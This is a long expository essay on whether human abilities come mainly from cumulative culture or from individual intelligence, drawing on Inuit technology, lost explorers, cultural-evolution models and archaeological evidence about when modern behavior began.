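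The Central Inuit, whose homeland includes the island, made parkas and trousers from caribou skins, because caribou hairs contain air and insulate better than the fur of seals or polar bears. They chose animals killed in the fall, when the fur was the right thickness, and softened each skin by stretching, scraping, moistening and restretching it. The parka's bell shape held in warm air but let moisture out when the wearer threw back the hood. They edged the hood with fur from a wolverine's shoulders, because frost is easier to clear from its uneven hairs. They wore five layers on their feet, from fur-lined stockings to double-soled boots. The women who sewed these clothes made thread from sinew along the caribou's spine and used needles so fine that the holes they made were narrower than the thread. A complicated double stitch kept the footwear waterproof.

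Somebody experimenting alone would be very unlikely to arrive at this outfit. A person who landed in November would already have missed that year's fall skins. Getting them the next year would take a bow that could kill caribou from a distance, and the only materials for one are driftwood, horn and antler, which are weak under tension. The Inuit reinforced the bow by lashing a web of sinew to its back, so anyone who wants the clothes has to invent this bow as well. Many features are also worth little without others. For example, a waterproof stitch doesn't help much if the needle leaves gaps around the thread. Testing a new design properly means wearing it in a winter storm, which may kill the experimenter if the design fails.

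The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees that no individual could acquire this much knowledge unaided, but attributes the difficulty to how much there is to learn. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, argues that an observant person could probably discover any single fact that foragers know, but nobody could discover all of them. Foragers can typically recognize hundreds of plant species, and sometimes thousands, and know uses for many of them.

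Food gives better evidence than Inuit clothing that people rely on practices they do not understand, since the seamstresses presumably understood why their clothes were warm. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that contains cyanide compounds. To make it safe, people scrape and grate the root, wash the fiber to extract the starch, and let the starch stand for a couple of days before cooking it. Many cooks in Central America add ash to ground maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a chronic disease. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, reports that people who were asked about the ash called it a custom and said it wasn't necessary. Experimenting could easily mislead a cook, because ash lowers the meal's calorie content and the harm from leaving it out takes time to appear.

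Today's cooks may not know what the ash does, but somebody may once have noticed that families who used it stayed healthier. Later generations could have kept the habit and forgotten the reason. So these cases show that a useful practice can survive when nobody understands why it works, but not that it arose that way.

### The lost explorers

King William Island is also where Sir John Franklin's expedition ended. Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveler, left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near the island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years. The name of the island's main harbor means "lots of fat". About sixty years later the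 Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island. He sought out the local Netsilik, who taught his crew to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog teams. The whole crew survived and completed the passage.

Boyd and colleagues regard such episodes as natural experiments, and they and Henrich have collected several. The expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led into the Australian interior in 1860 ended in disaster even though Aboriginal people helped them. In 1854, Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama after ignoring the advice of the local Cuna. When their fishhook broke, the men could not make another, and they failed to make spears, fish traps or canoes like those of the Cuna. They fired guns to signal one another, but the high-pitched sound did not carry through the forest as the low beat of Cuna drums did. They poisoned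 themselves with plants and a toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British party with Cuna guides found the rest.

These cases show that local knowledge matters a great deal. The explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so a difference in intelligence cannot explain why one group starved where the other lived well. But for the same reason, the comparison cannot show how much the human brain contributes. A chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka. Amundsen needed both good teachers and a mind that could learn a new way of life in a year or two.

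Henrich compares species by claiming that people would lose a survival contest in Darien against monkeys from another forest. Nobody has held such a contest, and a monkey might win because its gut and instincts suit forest food. His book also reports direct tests. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, describes one in which trained chimpanzees often beat people at recalling the order of digits that flashed briefly on a screen. Collins suspects that humans do have an advantage in raw brain power, and quick recall is a poor measure of the causal reasoning at which even Boyd and colleagues think humans excel.

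The explorer stories have other weaknesses as evidence. People remember expeditions that ended in disaster better than those that coped. Franklin's party was also far larger than the small groups in which the Netsilik lived, and lead from tinned food may have weakened his men.

A case from northwest Greenland avoids most of these problems. Explorers who wintered with the Polar Inuit in 1853 and 1861 found them without kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that other Inuit used to keep in heat. They could not hunt caribou, and caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. An epidemic in the 1820s had apparently killed the older people who knew how to make the missing things, and the survivors followed the custom of burying the dead with their possessions. In about 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with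 the lost tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

These people were at home in their environment, remembered that kayaks and bows existed, and badly needed them. Yet in 40 years nobody reinvented them. The Greenland case therefore seems to be stronger evidence than any lost expedition against the idea that people can quickly work out whatever tools a habitat requires. A similar loss in Tasmania figures more prominently in arguments about population size.

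### How copying can improve a design

If people live mainly by copying, something has to explain why the things they copy get better. Boyd and colleagues think it is a mistake to explain the improvement by how easy copying is, with one person doing the work of discovery and everyone else learning it with little effort. They attribute this explanation to supporters of the cognitive niche.

Suppose the right hunting method yields 10 units of food, a wrong one yields nothing, and working out the right one uses up 2. People who work it out for themselves gain 8. The first imitators copy these people and gain the full 10, so natural selection favors imitation. But as imitators become more common, they increasingly copy one another, and when the environment changes they go on copying methods that no longer work. Imitation spreads until imitators have the right method only 80 percent of the time.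 At that point they also gain 8 on average, and the population is no better off than it was before anybody imitated.

Copying therefore has to improve what people know as well as save them the effort of learning it themselves. It can do this if people rely on their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is not. For example, a hunter who happens to see a wounded bear leave a distinctive track can learn to recognize it, and everyone else can copy what the hunter learned.

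Designs can also improve over generations. People make the same tool slightly differently, whether through experiment or by mistake, and learners choose whom to copy. A boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting affects how far it shoots. If many learners do the same, good plaiting spreads because bows that have it tend to shoot farther, while the irrelevant features only add random variation. People also tend to copy those with prestige, so they don't have to judge every skill for themselves.

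The next generation keeps the better bow and starts from there, which is the ratchet effect. This makes better designs much easier to find, because about half of all small random changes to a reasonably good design improve it, whereas large random changes nearly always make it worse. Learners can also combine what they see. Someone who copies the shape of a bow from the best bowmaker in camp and the plaiting from the best hunter in the next camp may make a better bow than either of them, without inventing anything.

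The history of the kayak keel in West Greenland shows most of these steps. When guns arrived, hunters could not fire them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the kayak, which did not work. He then fastened a wooden plate to the stern, modeled on a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied Reimer anyway. Embarrassed by their crude rudders, they hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to steady the boat well enough for shooting. Over the next 50 years other hunters refined the design into the modern keel.

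Boyd and colleagues use this story to show how much copying and luck can achieve, but the story also involves a good deal of reasoning, since Reimer identified a problem and tried two sensible solutions. *Not by transmission alone* criticizes research on cultural evolution for studying how ideas spread and survive much more than how people invent them. Individual intelligence should matter most in invention.

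### Why would the better design spread?

The philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes think Henrich's account of selection is too vague. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2017), they find at least four selection processes in his book. People may preferentially copy well-designed tools. Genes may spread because they suit individuals who live with those tools. One package of customs may win followers from another, or one group of people may outbreed its rivals.

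How a custom spreads matters because Henrich believes that culture has shaped human genes. If neighboring peoples adopt the custom, their genes stay in the population, but if its users kill them and take their land, those genes disappear. Clarke and Heyes complain that Henrich treats conquest, migration and imitation all as competition between groups, though their genetic effects are very different.

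They also ask why people would copy good designs more often than bad ones. Henrich says that culture can be smarter than the people who use it, so the answer can't be that learners recognize the best design. But if learners copy good and bad designs equally often, the process favors whatever is easiest to copy, useful or not. Prestige can also mislead people. Henrich himself describes how crowds imitated a famous Everest climber who later froze to death.

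The best reply is that learners only need to judge results. Anyone can see whose arrow flies farthest, and if good archers tend to have good bows, copying good archers will spread good bows. Clarke and Heyes suggest a version of this reply themselves, though they doubt that it rules out a role for intelligence. It takes some intelligence to notice who is successful. And if older people have better tools, that may be because they spent years improving them by trial and error.

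The reply works well for bows but less well for ash in maize, because people eating a meal can't tell which cook's food prevents pellagra. Fijian food taboos raise the same difficulty. Women in the villages that Henrich studied avoid certain toxic fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces poisoning. They share the same taboos but explain them differently, and they learn them selectively from prestigious women. This selective learning explains why the taboos persist, but it assumes that prestigious women had the right ones in the first place.

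### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It describes a connected population as a collective brain that invents, stores and recombines knowledge, much as a network of neurons produces thoughts that no single neuron contains. On this view, most innovations come from luck, small improvements or combining existing ideas. Percy Spencer discovered the basis of the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had each read Thomas Malthus on population before thinking of natural selection.

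Such examples are more persuasive against the idea that progress depends on a few irreplaceable geniuses than against the idea that it depends on intelligence, since many people read Malthus and very few thought of natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich also acknowledge that lucky discoverers had minds prepared to recognize what they saw, and that nobody has systematically measured how much innovation is due to luck. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* gives reasoning a larger role, accepting that partial understanding can drive small improvements, but it attributes most large leaps to luck and recombination.

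### Farming, writing and science

The best evidence for the cultural view comes from recent history. Within about 11,000 years, people went from foraging camps to cities, and then to factories and spacecraft. Brains did not grow in that time, and only about a dozen generations have passed in the three centuries since industry began. Natural selection can alter a population over a dozen generations, but it could hardly have produced the minds for modern engineering in so many peoples at once. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, stress that cultural evolution produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution does. They also suggest that until recently human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of species with limited intelligence and no cultural learning. If so, the speed at which humans could produce new tools for new places set them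 apart for most of their history.

Accumulated culture can also explain why growth sped up, because some inventions make further accumulation easier. Farming let more people live close together. Writing, which the Polar Inuit lacked, preserved knowledge after the people who had it died. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that printing, broadcasting and the internet then made copying more accurate and connected many more people. They cite an analysis of 166 countries which found that new technologies have spread faster and faster over the past 200 years.

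Science added ways of checking ideas. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe scientific, legal and political institutions as products of cultural evolution that help groups reach better decisions. Tools and theories can also improve each other. Henrich notes that people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines, then used it to build better ones. Some inventions improve individual thinking directly. Many societies probably once had words only for one, two, three and "many", whereas a child who learns modern numerals can easily tell 35 cherries from 36.

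A change in the brain seems unlikely to be the main cause of the growth in human capability over the last 11,000 years. Pinker and Klein can accept this without giving up their theories, since both place the important changes in the mind much earlier. Those changes may still have been necessary for the later growth. The speed of that growth also doesn't show that culture accumulated in the same way 600,000 or even 50,000 years ago, when change was far slower.

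### Sterelny on behavioral modernity

In *From hominins to humans*, Sterelny extends the cultural explanation to that earlier period, arguing that people became behaviorally modern when they could pass on what they knew reliably and precisely enough for innovations to last. This required good conditions for learning as well as capable brains. The main evidence is the uneven archaeological record, in which supposed signs of a modern mind appear and disappear before the supposed breakthrough, and many disappear again after it. A gene that everyone carries is unlikely to vanish and return in this way, but a skill can vanish whenever one generation fails to learn it.

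Sterelny's later paper describes such learning among recent foragers. From about age three to twelve, children spend most of the day in mixed-age groups with little adult supervision. Among the BaYaka of the Congo, they play with real blades, get advice from slightly older children and watch adults working in the open. By six or seven, they have seen and tried the same tasks hundreds of times. Adults usually reserve explicit teaching for social rules, esoteric knowledge and the hardest skills.

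This account needs less exact copying than Henrich's. A child who misses something one day can learn it later, from someone else or by working the stone. Some skills, such as tracking, can't be copied movement by movement. Tracking consists largely of noticing and interpreting marks, and an expert can read combinations of tracks that nobody has shown them. Experimental evidence also suggests that the artisans who best reproduce traditional designs are the best at making new ones. This counts against a sharp contrast between tradition and understanding, because the same training seems to give people both.

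The theory's weak point is its dating, because play groups leave little for archaeologists to find. Sterelny has to infer them from later foragers, whose tools and resources people's own have increasingly resembled since about 100,000 years ago. Sterelny accepts that the theory can be tested only in "coarse, preliminary ways".

### Why only humans began

The cultural view explains how knowledge grew once it began to accumulate, but it has more trouble explaining why knowledge accumulated in only one lineage, when other apes also learn from one another. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, say that the adaptive reasons remain unclear. They propose that hunting and gathering led hominins to live and cooperate with unrelated people and to move often between camps, which created networks in which knowledge could build up.

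In a computer simulation by Muthukrishna and Henrich, cumulative culture started only under narrow conditions. Learners had to copy accurately and have access to many others, and it helped if a few individuals did not monopolize reproduction. The process was also more likely to start if the ancestors were already good at learning on their own, because otherwise they would have known little worth copying. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, also begin with a "highly intelligent" ape ancestor. Henrich thinks an environmental change well over a million years ago then started the process without any new genetic change. This does not explain why the other intelligent apes of the time did not develop cumulative culture too.

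Clarke and Heyes point out that Henrich's position is closer to Pinker's than it first appears, because Henrich holds that natural selection gave humans special abilities for learning from others. Those abilities are a change in the mind, even if culture helped to produce them. Heyes suggests instead that children acquire many of them from the people around them. One supporting study tested more than 100 infants with 11 gestures and found no evidence that they could imitate at any point in their first nine weeks. Even on Heyes's account, though, humans inherit a more tolerant temperament, a stronger tendency to attend to others, and more powerful general learning and memory than other apes do.

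## Whether human behavior changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago

Klein's and Sterelny's theories of modern behavior imply different patterns in the dates of finds. If the brain changed about 50,000 years ago, as Klein argues, ornaments, art and complex tools should be rare before then and common soon afterwards. If Sterelny is right, they should appear early, in scattered places, and then disappear again. This is hard to check because most of what people made has rotted away and archaeologists have dug much more in some countries than in others.

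### The European sequence

The idea of a sudden change began in Europe, where archaeologists first worked out the order of the Paleolithic layers. The archaeologist John Shea describes the contrast they saw in American Scientist. The Middle Paleolithic layers contain a narrow range of simple stone tools, any of which a skilled modern flintknapper can copy in minutes. The Upper Paleolithic layers contain long, regular blades, carved bone and antler points, signs of food storage, art and ornaments. These objects also vary more by region, so an archaeologist can easily tell whether a carved bone point comes from Spain, France or Germany. From the 1970s prehistorians called this contrast the "Upper Paleolithic Revolution". After a Cambridge conference in the late 1980s called "The Human Revolution", many of them applied the idea to the whole species.

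Paul Mellars of Cambridge University was among the best-known supporters of a late change. Stibbard-Hawkes's *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (2025) lists him among those who take personal ornaments and decorated objects as evidence of symbolic behavior. He was more cautious than Klein about whether the brain had changed, and warned against "pressing the evolutionary and cognitive implications of all this too far".

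The break in Europe is real, but *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals there at roughly the same time. We would expect a sharp break when immigrants arrive with a way of life they developed somewhere else. For example, iron, glass and brick appear abruptly in Australian soil from around 1800, but that isn't evidence of how quickly people in Europe and Asia invented them. To find out whether modern behavior developed quickly, archaeologists have to look at the places the immigrants came from.

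In the 1920s and 1930s, excavators in Africa and the Near East unexpectedly began finding the bones of *Homo sapiens* with Lower or Middle Paleolithic tools. At first they assumed that these people had lived just before the human revolution. But some of the skeletons, such as those from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, turned out to be 120,000 to 80,000 years old. Shea finds nothing like a human revolution just before *Homo sapiens* first appeared in southern Asia, China or Australia.

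### Correcting for decay

Preservation bias could create the false appearance of a revolution. Older objects have had longer to rot or wash away, so even if people had made ornaments at a constant rate for 200,000 years, archaeologists would find far more recent ones than old ones. The jump in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago might therefore only mark the point at which enough of them survive for archaeologists to notice. Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2023) tested this possibility in *Rapid increase in production of symbolic artifacts after 45,000 years ago*.

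Researchers correct for decay by dividing the number of finds from each period by the estimated share of material that still survives. If objects from 90,000 years ago are a third as likely to survive as objects from 45,000 years ago, each older find counts as three younger ones. With 10 finds from the older period and 30 from the younger, the corrected numbers would be equal. With 10 and 300, a tenfold rise would remain.

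The difficult part is estimating the rate of loss, which is not constant. Todd Surovell and colleagues published a widely used estimate in 2009. They compared the number of volcanic layers that survive on land with the number of eruptions that left traces in Greenland's ice, where much less is lost.

After the correction, a peak between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago remained, with no gradual increase before it. This is good evidence against the idea that decay over time has hidden a smooth build-up. But in a conference abstract with the same title, Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024) add that "research bias may explain much of the peak". Archaeologists have searched very intensively for objects of this age, especially in Europe, and a correction for decay does not adjust for that.

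The correction also can't account for objects made from materials that never last. If the people of one period carved wood and their descendants carved ivory, the number of finds would jump even though the amount of carving stayed the same. If archaeologists have found nothing from a period, the corrected number is still zero.

Kelly and colleagues provide the best quantitative evidence for a sudden rise in symbolic objects, but they do not conclude that the brain changed 45,000 years ago. According to Stibbard-Hawkes, they speculate that the cognitive capacity for culture appeared between 195,000 and 130,000 years ago, which would mean people were capable of making such objects roughly 100,000 years before the rise.

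### Older finds

McBrearty and Brooks argued that modern behavior built up gradually in Africa, and they objected to treating Europe as the standard. Later finds have supported their view that many modern behaviors are old. According to *A Paleolithic bird figurine from the Lingjing site, Henan, China* (2020), abstract engravings, pigments, ornaments and complex burials are three to ten times older than archaeologists accepted two decades earlier.

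Most of the dates in this list come from Stibbard-Hawkes. The date of the engraved core comes from Tercatin's *Prehistoric artifacts from Israel prove our ancestors made art 100,000 years ago*. The entries on the fire-making site and the two Indonesian pictures come from papers published in *Nature* between 2024 and 2026.

| Years ago | Find | Place | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps 500,000, at least 280,000 | Stone tools fixed to handles | Africa | The older date is less secure |
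| Perhaps 500,000, at least 295,000 | Pigment | South Africa; Kenya | Ochre also works as an adhesive or insect repellent |
| 476,000 | Timbers joined together | Kalambo Falls, Zambia | One site, though wood of this age hardly ever survives |
| More than 400,000 | Fire-making | Barnham, England | One site |
| Perhaps 164,000 | Stone heated to make it easier to flake | South Africa | The date is uncertain |
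| 142,000; 120,000; 80,000–70,000 | Shell beads | North Africa; the Levant; southern Africa | Klein does not accept pierced shells as clear evidence |
| About 100,000 | Deliberately engraved stone core | Manot Cave, Israel | Nobody knows what the lines meant |
| At least 67,800 | Hand stencil | Muna, off Sulawesi, Indonesia | No bones identify the maker |
| At least 51,200 | Painting of human-like figures with a pig | Sulawesi | No bones identify the maker |
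| About 35,000 | Ivory figure of a woman | Hohle Fels, Germany | None of the above |

Some of these dates have changed quickly, which is a good reason to be wary of confident claims about a "first". As recently as 2021, the oldest known painting on Sulawesi was a pig at least 45,500 years old. Before the Barnham discovery, the oldest direct evidence that people could make fire, rather than collect it from natural fires, was only about 50,000 years old. At Barnham, archaeologists found baked earth and fire-cracked hand-axes together with pieces of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint.

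The Indonesian dates are minimum ages. Researchers date the thin mineral crust that water running down the cave wall leaves over the paint, so the picture must be at least that old. The hand stencil is a serious problem for the idea that a mutation in Africa about 50,000 years ago changed human behavior. If members of our species made it, they had already been living some 10,000 kilometers away for a very long time when the mutation arose.

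In 2017, Klein still held the other finds to a strict standard, accepting only evidence such as representational art and beads carefully cut and ground into shape. This standard excludes pierced seashells, though people in three widely separated regions made beads from them. His stronger point is that most Middle Stone Age sites contain no proposed symbolic objects. The early finds show that people could make ornaments long before 50,000 years ago, but not that ornaments were common.

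### Innovations that came and went

A list of oldest examples also makes the record look more orderly than it is. It shows when each thing first appears but omits any later disappearances, so it nearly always suggests a steady build-up.

Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region. They found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviors arrived. They also disagree with McBrearty and Brooks's view that these behaviors built up gradually across the continent. Different innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods in which little changed. Scerri and Will think that people had similar mental abilities throughout but expressed them differently depending on factors such as how many people there were and how well connected they were.

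Some of the clearest examples come from southern Africa, where people started to make far more backed tools (stone blades with one edge deliberately blunted) between 65,000 and 60,000 years ago. *Howiesons Poort backed artifacts provide evidence for social connectivity across southern Africa* compares the shapes of these tools at seven sites, with Australian tools as an outside comparison, and takes the similarities as evidence that the groups were in contact. Earlier innovations in the region look less connected. According to *Experimentation preceding innovation in a MIS5 Pre-Still Bay layer* (2020), which describes finds from Diepkloof Rock Shelter, new tools and symbolic practices arose independently in various places and forms across the region.

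The timing was different in East Africa. *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* describes a long sequence of layers from a cave in Kenya's coastal forest. Excavators recovered more than 30,000 stone artifacts, 88 ostrich-eggshell beads, 27 marine-shell beads, 17 pieces of ochre and eight worked bones. The clearest change in the stone tools came about 67,000 years ago, after a period when few or no people used the cave. Toolmakers switched from limestone to quartz and chert and started making much smaller pieces. This change was fairly abrupt, but it came well before Klein's date.

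Shea looked at a longer period, recording which of five basic methods of working stone people used at East African sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old. The methods range from knocking flakes off a pebble to making tiny geometric pieces for arrows and other tools with handles. He found wide variation throughout, with no revolution and no steady accumulation of methods. Recent people have used all five methods, including the simplest, and some of their pebble tools look just like those of *Homo habilis*, so an archaeologist who judged them by these tools alone would badly underestimate their abilities.

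This test is useful for challenging the idea that early *Homo sapiens* made only primitive tools, but it is less informative about ornaments or language. Shea himself calls the five-part scheme a crude instrument. It records whether people used a method, but not how often or how well they used it.

Gaps in the record may also exaggerate how often innovations vanished. If archaeologists have only a handful of sites for 10,000 years in a large region, a tradition that continued throughout could easily seem to have died out. The Kenyan cave is valuable because its layers cover nearly the whole period at one site, which makes them easier to compare.

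Wadley (2021), in *What Stimulated Rapid, Cumulative Innovation After 100,000 Years Ago?*, still argues for a broad trend in which innovations accumulated visibly after about 100,000 years ago, "not as a revolution", but through feedback between technology, thinking and social life. Scerri and Will see less accumulation in the same record, and think it took many millennia before the ratchet effect could work in the African population. On either account, 50,000 years ago was not a turning point in Africa.

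Australia provides another test, because *Homo sapiens* reached it about 50,000 years ago, perhaps earlier. If those settlers had just acquired a modern mind, we might expect them to have left the same kinds of objects as the people who entered Europe. *Symbolic Revolutions and the Australian Archaeological Record* raises this question. Langley et al. (2019) reviewed the evidence for symbolic behavior in Australia, New Guinea and island Southeast Asia during the Ice Age, and rejected the long-held view that the region was culturally static. Recent discoveries changed the region's reputation, which seems to support Kelly and colleagues' warning about research bias.

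### Measuring the long run

Arguments about individual beads and engravings may never be settled, so some researchers have tried to measure change over the whole archaeological record. Paige and Perreault studied how complicated it was to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. They counted the distinct steps, such as preparing the surface to be struck, in each manufacturing sequence.

The researchers then estimated how complicated a tool could be if its maker did not inherit improvements from earlier generations. They based this on tools made by other primates, including chimpanzees, on experiments in which people with no experience tried to flake stone, and on random flaking. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, hominins used one to six steps to make a tool, which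 is within the range of these comparison cases. From then until about 600,000 years ago they used four to seven, which is at the edge of that range or slightly above it. After that the number rose quickly, to between five and 18.

The beginners in the experiments had modern brains and had grown up surrounded by manufactured tools, so an early hominin working alone would probably have managed less. If so, some tools from before 600,000 years ago may also have depended on inherited knowledge. In an earlier thesis, Paige (2022) concluded that the last common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals probably already had a capacity for cumulative culture like ours.

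The maximum number of steps rose more than the minimum. People who could carry out 18 steps still made some tools in five, which supports Shea's point that the maker of a simple tool may have been capable of more complicated ones. Later periods are better preserved, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated tool. That might explain some of the rise, but probably not a jump from seven steps to 18.

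In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Ivan Colagè and Francesco d'Errico assessed what a learner would have needed to acquire each of 103 cultural traits that emerged in the Paleolithic. They considered how close the learner had to be to the expert, whether the expert had to give deliberate guidance, and how often the lessons had to be repeated. They also considered whether the skill could be split into parts and whether people learned it from parents, other adults or peers. They conclude that hominins could explain things openly to one another by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with a mixture of gestures and words. They identify the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago as crucial for modern language.

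These dates depend on judgments about what people can learn without an explanation. Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that modern archaeologists did not grow up with these technologies and may misjudge how hard they are. Archaeologists could easily overestimate how much teaching the technologies required. BaYaka children learn a great deal without teaching, and Colagè and d'Errico themselves note that formal instruction may be rare or absent in some traditional societies. The 600,000-year date looks more believable because the count of toolmaking steps, a quite different measure, gives about the same date.

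A Japanese team led by Seiji Kadowaki focused on the period around 50,000 years ago, which neither of these measures does. *Innovation in stone tool technology involved multiple stages*, their 2024 paper, reports toolmakers' productivity, meaning how much cutting edge they got from a given amount of stone. Toolmakers who get more edge from the same stone can carry less and travel farther from a quarry. The team compared six cultural phases at sites in southern Jordan, spanning 50,000 years from the late Middle Paleolithic to the end of the Ice Age. If a technological revolution had helped *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia, productivity should have risen before the expansion or at its start. But the main rise came afterwards, when people began to make very small, narrow blades called bladelets.

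Other experiments fit this result. Shea reports that Metin Eren and colleagues found that full-sized blades do not yield more cutting edge from a given weight of stone than other tools do, contrary to an old belief. Large blades were one of the traditional signs of the Upper Paleolithic revolution, but their advantage may have been that their regular shape made them easier to fit to a handle. The Jordanian study covers only one region and one aspect of toolmaking, but it shows that changes archaeologists often treat as a single event could be thousands of years apart.

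### Were hand-axes cultural at all?

Most archaeologists assume that, from early on, hominins learned toolmaking from one another. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, question this for the hand-axe, the most familiar tool of the Lower Paleolithic. Hominins made hand-axes from about 1.76 million years ago until 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, in Africa, Europe and much of Asia, and the basic form hardly changed. Corbey and colleagues suggest that this form was at least partly under genetic control, as the nests and songs of some birds are.

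Their main argument is that copying should have produced more varied hand-axes. In experiments, people who copy an object typically get it wrong by 3 to 5 percent without noticing, and the errors build up as others copy the copies. If each error were a random 3 percent and nobody corrected it, the typical deviation would reach about 30 percent after 100 successive copies. Hominins made hand-axes for about 100,000 generations, yet one study of a large sample found less variation in size than copying errors should have produced. Richerson and Boyd, who otherwise give culture an enormous role in human evolution, had already pointed out that small, isolated groups should have developed different traditions.

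One objection is that hand-axes stayed the same because that shape worked. Corbey and colleagues reply that copying errors would have built up however closely the shape was tied to its use. This seems hasty, because a toolmaker whose hand-axe is too heavy to hold or too thick to cut will change it, whatever shape the teacher's had. Practical use could therefore stop small errors from building up. Hand-axes were also not completely uniform, since they generally became smaller, thinner and more finely made over time, and archaeologists have described regional differences.

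Genetic control remains a minority view, and Corbey and colleagues proposed it to provoke debate. Their more secure point is that nobody had tested the usual assumption against alternatives, such as each toolmaker working out much of the technique alone. Paige and Perreault found that toolmaking was close to the limit of what is possible without cumulative culture during the period when most hand-axes were made. If hominins were not accumulating knowledge then, the slow change in the early record does not show how fast culture normally accumulates. Researchers would instead need to explain the start of accumulation, hundreds of thousands of years before the Upper Paleolithic.

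### What living foragers would leave behind

To test whether people with modern minds always leave lasting symbols, Stibbard-Hawkes studied three groups whose minds are undoubtedly modern. The Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana all have complex languages, myths, music and rituals. Ethnographers had recorded nearly everything each group made, and Stibbard-Hawkes asked how much of it an archaeologist in the distant future would find.

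The inventories contain 256 kinds of object: 90 from the Hadza, 97 from the Mbuti and 69 from the G//ana. Stibbard-Hawkes listed the materials in each and sorted them by how well they last. Stone, bone, metal and eggshell usually survive, while wood, hide, seeds and plant fiber usually do not. He also marked every object that an observer might take as a sign of symbolic behavior. He defined these broadly, including toys, instruments, jewelry and decorated tools, so that any mistakes would tend to count against his argument.

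Objects with traded metal, glass or plastic would often survive, but nobody had those materials in the Paleolithic. Without them, the chance that a symbolic object contained anything durable was 6 percent for the Mbuti, 13 percent for the Hadza and 34 percent for the G//ana. Only seven kinds of symbolic object in the collection would last. Five incorporate beads, which in four cases are made of ostrich eggshell. The other two are a rattle containing bits of shell that nobody would recognize as worked, and a Mbuti ritual horn, which is sometimes made of ivory but more often of wood.

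The bark cloth that Mbuti women and men decorate with intricate patterns would disappear from the archaeological record, as would the dolls that Hadza children shape from unfired clay. Neither group has a recorded tradition of carving bone figures, and neither buries its dead with elaborate goods. The Hadza used to make beads from eggshell as well as from twigs, tubers and acacia pods, but they no longer use eggshell. The Mbuti would probably not qualify as modern humans by some of the criteria that archaeologists apply to the Paleolithic.

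An object's use also affects whether it lasts. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, tools for making other things have a 17 to 41 percent chance of containing a durable part, depending on the group, if they include no traded materials. For clothing, the chance is one or two percent. The archaeological record therefore preserves such tools far better than clothing, and a correction that treats all objects of the same age alike can't remove this bias.

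These results undermine Kelly and colleagues' explicit assumption that people who express symbols in ways that leave no trace will also do so in ways that leave one. The assumption fails for the Mbuti, and for the Hadza and G//ana it depends almost entirely on beads.

A lack of ornaments may be better evidence when it covers large populations over long periods. Stibbard-Hawkes counted kinds of object, not how many of each people made, and a community that wears eggshell necklaces for centuries will lose many beads. A continent also contains many communities. If a third of them worked in eggshell, ivory or stone, archaeologists should eventually find something. So a lack of ornaments at one site or in one valley means very little, but a lack across all of Africa for 100,000 years would need an explanation. The African record from before about 150,000 years ago comes fairly close to such a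 gap.

### From beads to symbols

Stibbard-Hawkes accepts for the sake of argument that beads and engravings are good evidence of symbolic thought when archaeologists find them. Verpooten and De Tiège (2025) doubt this in *Animal artefacts challenge archaeological standards for tracing human symbolic cognition*, pointing out that animals make decorative objects too. Male bowerbirds build elaborate structures and arrange colorful objects around them to attract females, but few people think the birds have language.

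Kuipers (2022), in *The problem with symbolic behaviour*, sets out the usual reasoning using the small seashells from Blombos Cave. Somebody collected the shells, and they have holes that natural damage does not explain. The holes are near the lip, where they would not have helped anyone reach the animal inside. Wear on the shells suggests that they rubbed against skin, thread and one another, so it is reasonable to conclude that people wore them as beads. The next step, from beads to symbols, is based on traces of ochre and the way the shells lay in clusters.

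The claim that Paleolithic ornaments were symbols is hard to justify. A wedding ring has meaning because people share a convention about it, and nobody could recover that convention from the ring alone. Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi (2026) argue in *Symbolism Without Symbols?* that archaeologists who interpret ornaments as symbols often invent meanings rather than recover the original ones. They add that many animals would qualify as symbol users if researchers applied the same criteria to every species. They would rather study how techniques developed over very long periods than search for individual symbolic objects.

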